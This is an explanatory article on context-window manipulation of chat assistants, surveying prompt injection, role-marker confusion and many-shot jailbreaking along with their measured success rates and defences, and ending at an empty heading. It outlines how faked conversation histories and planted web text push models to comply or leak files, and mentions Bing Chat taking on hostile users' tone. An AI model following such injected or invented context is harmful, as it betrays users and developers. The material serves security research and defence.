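# Context-Window Manipulation as an Attack on Chat Assistants, 2022 to 2024

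## What is in a chat assistant's context window, and who can write to it?

A chat assistant is a program that answers typed requests with text from a large language model. The best-known assistants of 2022 to 2024 were OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The model reads text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the text it can take into account at once. Context-window manipulation is a family of attacks in which a person who controls some of the text in the window uses it to make the assistant do something its developer or user did not want. The attacker does not need access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and often needs no skill beyond writing.

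### One text, rebuilt at every turn

A language model only continues text, and developers build the conversation on top of that. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of a model without chat training, which might follow the question "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?" because the text could plausibly be a list of sums. Early users got round this by typing labels for a user and an assistant, which made an answer the most likely continuation.

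Developers later automated the trick with code called a chat template. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the template turns a list of messages into a single string in a fixed format. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's model to outside programmers in March 2023, programmers sent it a list of messages, but the model still received one sequence of tokens, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* explained.

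The model also keeps nothing between requests, so it processes each turn of a chat separately, as *Unmasking Context Injection on Interactive Large Language Models* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out. When a user asks a tenth question, the application sends the developer's standing instructions, the nine earlier questions and answers, and the new question, and the model processes all of it from the start. The assistant seems to remember the conversation because the application resends this transcript, so anyone who can alter the transcript can alter what the assistant takes to have happened. Once the transcript outgrows the window, the application has to drop or shorten something.

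Several parties contribute text to the context window, and the user sees only some of it. The table shows the usual arrangement, but products differ, especially in what they display.

| Part of the window | Who writes it | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | The developer of the application | Usually not |
| Earlier turns | The user and the model, or whoever supplies the history | Yes, on a chat page |
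| Current message | The user, including anything the user pastes or attaches | Yes, though few people read all they paste |
| Retrieved passages (documents or web text that the application fetches) | The authors of those documents | Often only as a link or citation |
| Tool results (output of a search, a calculation, a piece of code) | A program, which may pass on text from strangers | Sometimes, often in shortened form |
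| Stored memory (notes from earlier conversations) | The application or the model | Depends on the product, often on a separate page |

The role labels in a context window don't distinguish every source of text. DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, a copy of the rules for model behaviour that OpenAI published in May 2024, lists five roles: platform (OpenAI), developer, user, assistant and tool. Retrieved passages and stored memory have no role of their own, so the application has to put them under one of the five, and a stranger's words can end up under a label that the model was trained to treat as trusted.

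The lower rows of the table list the parts of the context window that people outside the conversation can write to. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied this when companies had just begun to connect assistants to search engines and email. The Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser could read whatever page the user had open, and they found that it also read text on the page that the user couldn't see. They also noted that a memory add-on for ChatGPT could save a conversation together with the documents retrieved during it. A hostile passage could then return in a later session, after the user had closed the page it came from.

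Who writes the earlier turns in a conversation depends on how one reaches the model. A programmer who uses a programming interface (API) supplies the history. Anthropic's current guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the caller sends the full conversation every time, and the assistant's turns in it need not have come from Claude. The interface was already stateless in May 2024, as a version of Anthropic's *Request and response examples for the Messages API* from that month shows. (A 2026 test feature lets Anthropic's server hold the conversation for a few minutes between requests.) There are legitimate reasons to invent a turn, such as showing the model the format an answer should have. The caller may also write the first words of the reply.

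On a web page, the server keeps the history and the user can add only a new message. Wei and colleagues consider this harder to attack, but not impossible, since the new message may itself contain text made to look like a conversation history.

### Role markers

The model receives one string, so the string must include role markers, which show who wrote each part. The early markers were ordinary words. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), which documents a family of Chinese models, credits one of the earliest formats to Anthropic. That format put a label for the human before each request and a label for the assistant before each answer. Models learned it easily, but the same words are common in ordinary text, and the report raises the concern that a model might fail to distinguish a label from an ordinary use of the word.

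OpenAI's alternative was Chat Markup Language, or ChatML, which marks the start and end of each message with special tokens that never occur in pretraining text. According to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model in ChatGPT at the time, on these tokens. OpenAI's server also rejected user messages that contained them.

Ordinary software that reads a structured file follows fixed rules about where a field begins and ends, and treats everything inside the field as data, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no such step. It processes message markers through the same computation as every other token, and training only makes certain behaviour likely after them. Wei and colleagues found that models including ChatGPT and Llama 2 would also accept a conversation laid out with markers other than their own, as long as its general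 shape was familiar. Models also learn from training which messages take priority. OpenAI tells programmers that the model should follow developer messages regardless of what the user sends, but no separate mechanism in the model enforces this.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes modern models as following their template with perfect consistency. This seems fair for format, since trained models answer where an answer belongs and then stop. But it doesn't establish whether they attribute each passage to the right author, which Ye and colleagues found a way to measure.

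Researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own private reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which role's markers surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the markers' effect on that activity. They then ran the probe on real conversations. In a short chat about gardening, it gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers. The passage's style was enough for the probe to classify it as reasoning, even when the markers contradicted it.

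The test most relevant to attacks used 200 conversations and four models. Text written like a user's message but wrapped in tool markers still scored between 76% and 88% as user text, and never above 20% as tool output. A probe measures an internal signal that does not necessarily control behaviour, but here attacks succeeded more often when the probe's score was higher. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (an assistant that carries out tasks with tools) leak a file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the planted command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest. All four models had at most about 120 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest models. The four are also newer than the assistants of 2022 to 2024, which probably kept roles apart no better, though nobody ran this test on them.

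### How the windows grew

According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a context window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay. The system prompt, the conversation so far and the answer all had to fit in it. That spring, OpenAI sold GPT-4 with a window of 8,000 tokens, or 32,000 at double the price.

Context windows grew sharply in 2023 and 2024. On 11 May 2023 Anthropic expanded Claude's from 9,000 tokens to 100,000. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) describes a test in which staff loaded the whole of *The Great Gatsby* (72,000 tokens) with one line altered and asked the model to spot the change. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo reached 128,000 in November. On 21 November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) announced 200,000, regaining a lead that, as the programmer Simon Willison (2023) remarked, Claude had only just lost. Google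 (2024) presented Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024 with an experimental window of 1 million tokens, at first only for developers in a private preview. On 14 May Velloso and Woodward (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models*, invited developers to sign up for 2 million. In late 2026 the largest windows are still usually about 1 million tokens, judging by the model pages OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (1,050,000) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (1 million), and by Google's *Long context*, which lists 1 million or more for many Gemini models.

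Context windows grew from 4,000 tokens to a million, a factor of 250, in little more than a year. Users could now submit a contract or a whole codebase instead of a few pages, and attackers could fit in thousands of invented exchanges instead of a handful. People also began to load material that no human had read through, which made it much easier for a planted sentence to go unnoticed.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

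Text in the window can change how a model behaves as well as give it facts. If the window holds three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model will most likely supply the French, even though nobody asked for a translation. This is in-context learning, which Anthropic defines as learning from the information in the prompt alone, with no further training. Each example is called a "shot". The model's weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the window.

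A model's tendency to refuse comes from its weights. After the first stage of training, developers train the model further on sample conversations and human ratings of its answers, rewarding it for declining harmful requests, such as requests for instructions for making a weapon. This makes the tendency strong, but the model can still comply, because its response also depends on everything else in the context window, which may push it towards compliance. For this reason, some products add a guardrail classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe.

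A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce what it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is text that the model should treat as data but follows as an instruction, and it is indirect when it arrives through a document, a web page or a tool. In a typical jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the victim is the developer, whose rules the model breaks, whereas the victim of an indirect injection is usually the user. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and a sentence on that page makes the assistant do something else. The injected instruction may be one that a model would never refuse, such as forwarding an email, so refusal training does not help much.

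Writers have used "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently. Greshake and colleagues (2023) also used "prompt injection" for getting round content restrictions. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) admitted that he had long regarded jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, until an online discussion changed his mind. Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection", opened a March 2024 post by complaining that people confuse the two (Willison, 2024). His definition, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, covers only attacks on applications that join untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt.

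He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A carelessly written website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so if the visitor types a fragment of a command, the database runs it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. The same fix is not available for a language model because it has no second input channel.

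The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections is still unclear in places. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as a prompt injection if the user's message imitates a more trusted role, for example by faking the assistant's earlier answers. That is sensible given their subject, but it means the same attack can have different names in different papers.

### What an attack success rate measures

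Most of the evidence on these attacks consists of attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The judge can be a person, a search for certain phrases, or another language model. Some injections are easy to judge. Ye and colleagues, for example, checked whether the agent had uploaded the file. Success rates for jailbreaks are less reliable because the judge has to decide whether an answer actually gives the harmful help requested.

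Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out how soft. Let α be the true share of successes, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate a study should expect to report is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rate is 0.60 for one system and 0.46 for the other. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of the real successes and counts 30% of the failures as successes. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%. An earlier jailbreak study, which they cite, reported this kind of uneven error in practice. Its judges often marked one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with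 other models.

The choice of test requests matters at least as much. One large comparison of jailbreaks used 160 supposedly forbidden requests, and between 31% and 52% of them succeeded with no attack, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, including a question about how to use adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were fine.

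Success rates also depend on the number of tries. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a request that succeeds with probability p on a single try succeeds at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1% and K is 392, that probability is 98%. One 2023 paper sampled 392 answers per request for its own method but only one for a rival method, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues also put the 160 requests, unaltered, to the smallest Llama 2 chat model fifty times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the large comparison had scored 88% on that model, under a slightly different judge, and most of the others had scored below 60%. A success rate therefore means little without its judge, list of requests and number of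 tries, and rates from different papers are seldom comparable.

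## How many invented examples change an assistant's behaviour?

If an invented chat history shows an assistant answering harmful questions, the model may continue that pattern as it would continue a list of translations. Researchers first measured this with 20 examples or fewer, about the most that many context windows could hold in 2023.

### The in-context attack

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, named this the in-context attack. (They are not the Wei and colleagues who wrote *Unmasking Context Injection*.) They put 1 to 20 examples of compliance before a request from AdvBench, a list of about 500 harmful requests, and counted how often the model complied. They scored each answer with both a search for refusal phrases and a judging model, and a person settled disagreements between the two.

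| Examples | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | did not fit | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | did not fit | did not fit | did not fit | 81% |

Five examples had almost no effect on GPT-4, but with ten it complied almost half the time. The three open models had windows of 4,096 tokens, and Llama 2's long system prompt took up a good part of its window. On a second list of requests, HarmBench, GPT-4 complied 11% of the time with no attack and 65% of the time with 20 examples, so some of the successes on that list were not due to the examples.

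The examples could be about something quite different from the final request. Wei and colleagues explain this with a simple model of the assistant as a mixture of two distributions over replies, one harmful (P_H) and one safe (P_S):

P = λ P_H + (1 − λ) P_S.

Here λ is the weight on the harmful distribution. Safety training makes λ small, but they argue that it can't realistically make it zero. Each harmful example in the window is more probable under P_H than under P_S, by a factor of at least e^Δ, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of P_H by at least that factor. They prove that the attacker can bring the expected harmfulness of the reply within ε of what P_H alone would give by supplying k examples, where

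k ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)).

The number of examples an attacker needs depends on the weight λ only through its logarithm. If Δ = 1, a value invented for illustration, training that cuts λ to a tenth means the attacker needs ln 10, or about 2.3, more examples. The proof assumes that P_H and P_S don't themselves respond to the context, which is a large simplification. If that assumption held exactly, the remaining gap between the model's behaviour and P_H would shrink exponentially as examples accumulated. Later measurements showed that it shrinks more slowly, but they didn't contradict the warning about safety training.

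By the same reasoning, putting examples of refusal in the window should work as a defence. For a well-trained model the term ln(1/λ) becomes ln(1/(1 − λ)), which is close to zero, so a few refusals should be enough. With two refusals at the start of Vicuna's window, the success rate of a one-example attack fell from 8% to 1%, but that of a ten-example attack fell only from 87% to 56%. Wei and colleagues mentioned in passing that a developer could put the refusals after the conversation instead, and a test in 2026 showed that this was a good idea.

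### From 20 examples to 256

Anthropic's many-shot jailbreaking study, published in April 2024, extended the attack to the new, longer context windows. The researchers sent the model a single query containing up to 256 invented exchanges, followed by the question they wanted answered. Anthropic notes that the basic attack requires the programming interface.

There were three kinds of test. The first used harmful questions about violence and hatred, deception, discrimination, and regulated goods and services such as drugs and gambling. The second used yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy. The third used harmless questions, but with examples in which an assistant insulted the person asking. The final question in that test gives no reason for a refusal, so any insult in the reply must come from the pattern in the window.

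Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. The attack never worked with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. On the harmful questions, the share of harmful replies was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens, the longest the researchers tried. They also ran the yes-or-no questions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B, and about 128 examples were enough for every model. That figure shouldn't be applied to requests for weapon instructions, for example, because a one-word answer is much easier to change than a page of forbidden advice. Google's models were left out because their interface did not report the probabilities needed for the study.

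If 256 exchanges take up about 70,000 tokens, each exchange averages roughly 270 tokens. A context window from early 2023 could then hold about 15 exchanges, and a million-token window could hold about 3,700.

Some of the team repeated the experiment on HarmBench with separately written code. Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 harmful requests after 128 examples. It had complied with only 2% under PAIR, an automated method that was the most successful attack HarmBench's developers had tried on it. Anthropic used GPT-4 to judge the answers, while HarmBench used a specially trained model, but the two judges agreed on 91% of about 200,000 sample answers, so the change of judge doesn't explain a gap this wide.

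Still, 31% is far from "consistently". Anthropic suspects this figure is an underestimate, because the attack did worst on the kinds of request with the fewest examples to draw on. HarmBench's requests may also be harder. The study has no error bars, and outsiders can't rerun most of it because it relies on private models and data.

The variety of the examples mattered a great deal. When the final question was about deception and every example concerned discrimination, the attack failed. When the examples came from all the categories except deception, it worked as well as it did with examples of deception. Results were similar for most of the other categories. One plausible explanation is that a narrow set of examples is consistent with an assistant that has one particular prejudice, while a broad set is consistent only with an assistant that answers everything. An attacker therefore doesn't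 need to have any of the information they are seeking. Anthropic suggests that one long and varied set might work as a "universal" jailbreak, though it did not test one across every kind of request.

### The fitted law

The study's most useful result is a formula that relates the number of examples to the chance of a harmful reply:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C n^(−a) + K.

P is the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful reply after n examples, and log is the natural logarithm. E is an average over many questions and sets of examples. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the minus sign makes the left-hand side positive. A value of 0 would mean the harmful reply was certain, and larger values mean it was less likely.

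On the right, C sets the height of the curve. After one example the value is C + K, so a model with a large C starts with a low chance of giving the harmful reply. The exponent a sets how fast the value falls with further examples, and K is the level it approaches as the number of examples grows. If K is 0, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with slope −a and an intercept of log C at n = 1. All five models followed such a line after enough examples.

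Measuring the probability of a harmful reply makes the trend visible long before such a reply appears in a sample. Counting harmful replies would be simpler, but it would miss most of the trend the formula describes. If the chance of a harmful reply rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a researcher who samples 500 answers will probably see 500 refusals both times.

Here is an example with invented values. Let K = 0 and take e to the power −C n^(−a), which turns the average back into a probability. (This gives a typical value, the geometric mean, and not the exact average success rate.)

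| Examples (n) | C = 8, a = 0.5 | C = 16, a = 0.5 | C = 8, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 2% |

With C = 8 and a = 0.5, the probability is about 2% at 4 examples and 37% at 64. If safety training doubles C, the attack still works but needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability, so the model reaches 37% at 256 examples instead of 64. A test with only 4 examples would show the probability falling from 2% to 0.03%, but would not show that longer attacks still work.

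With K = 0, the number of examples that brings the left-hand side down to some level L is (C/L)^(1/a). Doubling C therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/a), which is 4 when a is 0.5 and 1,024 when a is 0.1, so the delay can be short or very long depending on the exponent. With a = 0.5, the 250-fold growth of windows by early 2024 would cancel about a 16-fold increase in C. Anthropic accepts that a delay might be enough for a product with a fixed window, but doubts that it would last.

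P in the formula is the probability of one exact reply, and a long reply has a tiny probability even when the model is sure to say something similar. On the insults test, the left-hand side stayed around 100, which means any exact insult was almost impossible, yet Claude 2.0 insulted the user in nearly every answer with the longest prompts. The law gives a success rate only for very short replies, such as yes or no.

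The power law also breaks down with no examples, because n^(−a) is infinite when n is 0. An appendix gives a variant, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−a) + K, where n_c is another fitted constant. This equals C + K when n is 0 and fits the data better at small n, though Anthropic concedes that the better fit may be due only to the extra constant.

### Why examples can override training

Anthropic describes many-shot jailbreaking as a special case of in-context learning. The main evidence is that the probability of the right answer on harmless tasks also improved as a power of the number of solved examples in the prompt. The researchers tested this on six ordinary question sets, including tests of trivia and common sense. If the same mechanism produces both effects, a developer who removes the weakness may also remove the model's ability to learn from a prompt, which is one of the main things customers pay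 for.

Similar curves don't prove a shared mechanism, so the paper also derives the curve in a simplified model. In this model, an attention head, one component of the network, reads a vector from each example and averages the vectors. By the central limit theorem, the average of n vectors differs from its long-run value by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. The errors point in random directions and cancel to first order, leaving a correction of order 1/n, so the success rate approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. Anthropic left it to later work to determine whether anything like this happens inside Claude.

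In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before the same harmful question, recorded the model's activity at the last token, and plotted it on a map built from harmful and harmless questions asked on their own. With one example, the activity lay among the harmful questions, where the model refuses. It moved further away with each increase, and at 16 examples it lay among the harmless ones. The examples seem to gradually weaken whatever internal signal normally leads to a refusal.

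Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as temporary fine-tuning, in which reading N harmful examples shifts the model's activity roughly as training on them would. They observed the drift fairly directly, but the theory is looser than their word "proves" suggests, because it holds only to a first approximation and for small changes. Their formula for the shift also divides the sum of the examples' effects by N, so as written it gives the average effect and doesn't explain why 16 examples move the model further than two.

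If in-context learning drives the attack, then models that learn faster from examples should be easier to attack. Anthropic found this in the Claude 2.0 family, where larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer examples. But in an appendix, which tested an older family of models, a formula with the same exponent at every size fitted the results well on two ordinary benchmarks, and size changed only the constant term. That formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions. The claim that bigger models are more vulnerable therefore rests on some tasks in one company's models, which is too little evidence to treat it as a general law.

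In-context learning of compliance can't fully explain the change in behaviour either, since Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that harmless filler can have a similar effect.

### Training against the attack

A developer could prevent the attack entirely by going back to short context windows, but customers want long ones. Anthropic therefore tested whether more training would help, and used the fitted law to judge the results. It hoped for a smaller exponent, ideally close to 0, or a larger K. A larger C would only increase the number of examples the attack needs.

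Ordinary safety training produced the larger C. The researchers tracked how the law changed during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it gets rewards for them. Both made a harmful reply less likely when the context window held no examples, but neither lowered the exponent.

Anthropic's researchers then trained models directly against the attack. For fine-tuning, they built conversations with up to ten harmful examples followed by a proper reply, and tested the trained model with up to 30. For reinforcement learning, they gave a smaller Claude 2.0 model similar prompts and penalised it when it complied. As before, training raised the starting point but barely changed the exponent. Anthropic wrote that the training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

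This became the study's best-known lesson, but a later experiment partly contradicts it. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 items, a mixture of attacks with proper replies, ordinary conversations and number puzzles. (Nina Panickssery had also worked on the Anthropic study.) They then attacked the model with up to 48 examples. On the insults test, training raised the share of acceptable replies from 3% or 4%, depending on the judge, to at least 97%. On one set of harmful questions, the share rose from about 55% to 98%. More importantly, the slope flattened, and on some of the tests it vanished.

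Ackerman and Panickssery think this training worked where Anthropic's had not because their attacks were varied. Half of the attacks marked the speakers with unfamiliar labels, and they report that without those, the trained model did not generalise beyond its training set. Their attacks were also longer, with up to 65 examples compared with Anthropic's ten, which may have helped.

The trained model could still learn from harmless examples. It did as well as the original on a task where it had to work out the rule from solved cases, without instructions. It also refused fewer innocent requests than before. This suggests that a model can resist this attack and still learn in context, at least for simple tasks. Its style was slightly worse. In long friendly conversations, judging models shown both replies chose the original model's 53% of the time and the trained model's about 20%.

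But the experiment used one small model with a window of 8,192 tokens. On one set of harmful questions the slope had not disappeared, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful replies would return at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. The attack would again be delayed, though for longer. They add that training on longer attacks might push the limit further. A test on a large model with a window of a million tokens would be useful, because the difference between a small slope and no slope matters much more at that length.

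Ackerman and Panickssery's results also differ from Anthropic's on a simpler precaution, in which the server strips the genuine role markers from whatever the user sends, so that an attacker has to mark the invented speakers in some other way. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, this alone raised the share of acceptable replies to 99% or 100% on all three sets of harmful questions. Anthropic had found that changing the labels moved the curve up or down without changing its slope, and seemed to make the attack slightly stronger. It also found that, as the examples accumulate, the model's internal representation of an unfamiliar label comes to resemble that of a real one. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model failed to understand the new labels, in which case the precaution would work less well on models that need it more.

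### Adding text around the prompt

Another defence is to change the prompt instead of the model. Anthropic tested two ways of doing this on Claude 2.0 against an attack of 205 examples, which had a 61% success rate without either defence. Putting 20 examples of refusal before the incoming prompt, following Wei and colleagues, lowered the success rate to 54%. Putting a written warning before the prompt and a short reminder after it lowered the rate to 2%. Results were similar for shorter attacks.

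The warnings take almost no effort to add, but Anthropic had not yet measured whether they made the model worse at ordinary work, and said that someone should. *PANDAS* (2025), a paper on long-context jailbreaks, reports that a similar reminder protected Llama 3.1 8B against short attacks but helped less as the number of examples grew, and that at 128 examples the attack succeeded more often with the reminder than without it. Both the model and the wording differed from Anthropic's, so it's hard to tell which explains the different result. Still, a developer would be unwise to assume that the 2% figure would hold for another model.

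Twenty refusals at the start did little, while the warning that worked was partly placed after the question. This suggests that position matters, which Chen and colleagues tested in 2026. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds one example of a harmful request and a clear refusal after the user's question. The example is the same for every user and attack, and the developer can add it without access to the model's weights.

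They attacked Llama 3.1 8B with many harmful examples on HarmBench and moved the safety example around:

| Position of the one safety example | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety example | 63.5% |
| At the start | 58.0% |
| In the middle of the attack | 42.5% |
| After the question | 4.2% |

With the example at the end, the attack's success rate on HarmBench also fell for the other models, from 39.5% to 3.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 10.2% to 4.5% for GPT-4o, and from 10.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two drops were smaller because the attack seldom worked on those models even without the example. As the attack grew from 32 to 256 examples, its success rate against the defended Llama model never rose above about 4%. Without the defence, the rate peaked at 64 examples, so the steady climb that Anthropic saw in Claude 2.0 doesn't happen in every model.

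The side effects were small. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a reply on Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78.1% to 77.8%. On one test of needless refusals, the model's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, while a rival defence that retrains the model raised it to 28.0%. On a second test, Qwen's rate rose from 1.6% to 3.2%.

There are two reasons to wait for an independent replication. Chen and colleagues label their main comparison as using 32 examples, but its undefended rates match those they give elsewhere for 64 examples (Llama) and 256 (Qwen). They also report a success rate of exactly 0.0% for two multi-turn attacks on all four models and both lists of requests, and sixteen such zeros are unusual in this field.

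Their explanation also has a gap. They write that the safety example pulls the model's internal state at the harmful question back towards refusal. But models such as Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so nothing placed after the question can change the state at the question. It can only change the state later, where the reply begins. Perhaps the model just continues the most recent pattern, which is now a refusal. That would explain why position matters without a theory of hidden fine-tuning.

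### Why Anthropic published the attack

In a post on 2 April 2024, Anthropic explained why it was publishing an attack that worked on its own product. It wanted other researchers to know about the problem so that a fix would come sooner. It had already shared the details in confidence with academics and competitors, and hoped to make such openness normal among developers. It thought others would soon find the attack anyway, because it is simple and short versions were already in print. It also judged that the models of the day could not yet cause a true catastrophe but that future ones might, so it was better to work on jailbreaks before then. The company had already put some defences in place on its own systems, though it did not list them all.

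The most convincing argument is that others could have rediscovered the method. Wei and colleagues had posted their results six months earlier, and anyone with a longer context window and enough time could have tried more examples. The paper acknowledges that malicious users can easily adopt the method. It also cautions developers that the longer window seemed a harmless improvement but allowed an attack that nobody had tested for before release.

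The argument that relied on models being weak held only for a limited time. By 2026 Anthropic was releasing Claude Fable 5 with separate classifiers to detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses, and was drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

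## Does sheer length weaken an assistant's safeguards?

A prompt with 256 invented exchanges is also very long. Under the many-shot scaling law, the examples produce the effect, but if length also contributes, an attacker could weaken the safeguards by filling the window with almost anything.

Length can weaken an assistant's safeguards through truncation or dilution. In truncation, the application drops old text because the window is full, so the model never receives it. In dilution, the model receives everything, but the developer's instructions make up a small part of the text and have less influence on the reply. People call both "context stuffing", which is unfortunate because dilution happens inside the model, while truncation is a fault in ordinary code that a programmer can fix without changing the model.

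### When the window overflows

Suppose an assistant has a window of 4,096 tokens, a common size in early 2023. The system prompt takes 500 tokens, the application keeps another 500 free for the reply, and each turn (a question with its answer) takes 300. That leaves 3,096 tokens for the conversation, enough for ten turns with 96 tokens to spare. An eleventh turn would exceed the limit by 204 tokens, so some text has to be removed.

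The simplest rule is to delete the oldest message first, since recent messages usually matter most. The oldest message is the system prompt, so an application that treats it like any other message deletes it at the eleventh turn, along with every rule the developer wrote. This frees 500 tokens, and the chat continues without a visible error. The application doesn't start deleting the conversation itself until the twelfth turn, when the total is 4 tokens over the limit.

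A pasted document of about 2,300 words would overflow this window in the first message instead of after eleven turns, whether or not the user meant any harm.

Truncation does not affect the model's refusal training, which is in the weights. An assistant that has lost its system prompt will probably still decline to explain how to make a weapon. The rules at risk are those specific to the product, such as which topics a bank's assistant should avoid or which customer data it must keep private.

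The remedy is to reserve space for the system prompt and fit the conversation into the rest. In the example, the application would then drop the first turn and keep the developer's rules throughout the chat. However, the first turn may contain something important, such as a user's mention of an allergy. Larger windows make overflow rarer. On the same assumptions, a million-token window holds 3,330 turns, so overflow is now more likely to come from long documents and tool results than from conversation.

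*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) describes a tool that generates hostile web pages and tests whether a browser's built-in assistant obeys them. It reports that stuffing the assistant's context window becomes effective once a page takes up more than 60–70% of it, as the system prompt is "progressively displaced".

The 60–70% figure is at best a guess that someone could test. It appears in a single sentence, with no table, number of trials or named assistant behind it. The test assistant was a simplified one built for the purpose, and the paper labels its main comparisons "illustrative" or "projected", yet its abstract presents the projected failure rates, 58% to 74%, as findings about real products. The figure also conflicts with Cohen's definition, under which stuffing works by making the system prompt, the user's request and the page together exceed the window. If a page fills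 65% of a 128,000-token window, the system prompt and request would have to exceed 44,800 tokens before anything overflowed. Dilution could begin earlier, but the paper has no experiment that separates it from truncation.

The same paper proposes reserving a fixed part of the window for the system prompt, for example the first 20% and the last 10%. The principle is sound, but the paper doesn't test it, and the shares seem larger than necessary, since a 500-token system prompt needs only 500 reserved tokens.

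### Bing Chat's long conversations

Microsoft ran into trouble with long conversations in February 2023, without any planted document or invented history. A little over a week after the company opened its AI search engine to a limited group of testers, *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone.

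The post explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes took on the user's tone. Microsoft added that the change of tone took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it. Some users were therefore evidently pressing the model hard, even if nobody was mounting an attack in the usual sense.

Microsoft then limited conversations to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After 5 turns, the user had to clear the context and start again. The limits began on 17 February, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers*. In the company's data, the vast majority of users found their answer within 5 turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so the cap had little effect on most people.

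Microsoft published no measurements that would settle whether Bing's odd behaviour came from truncation or dilution. A later document, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), calls the problem "conversational drift" and says that before each reply the model received the user's message, the recent conversation history, the system prompt and the top search results. If the February version worked the same way, the application supplied the system prompt every time, so the odd behaviour did not come from losing it. The word "recent" suggests that older turns did drop out, which might explain some of the confusion over questions. The copying of tone looks more like in-context learning, since a hostile conversation gives the model examples to imitate.

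Microsoft soon raised the cap to six turns, and by 1 June it was 30 turns per session and 300 per day, as Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported. Thirty turns is twice the length at which the trouble had first appeared, so Microsoft had presumably found other ways to control it.

### Filling the window with harmless text

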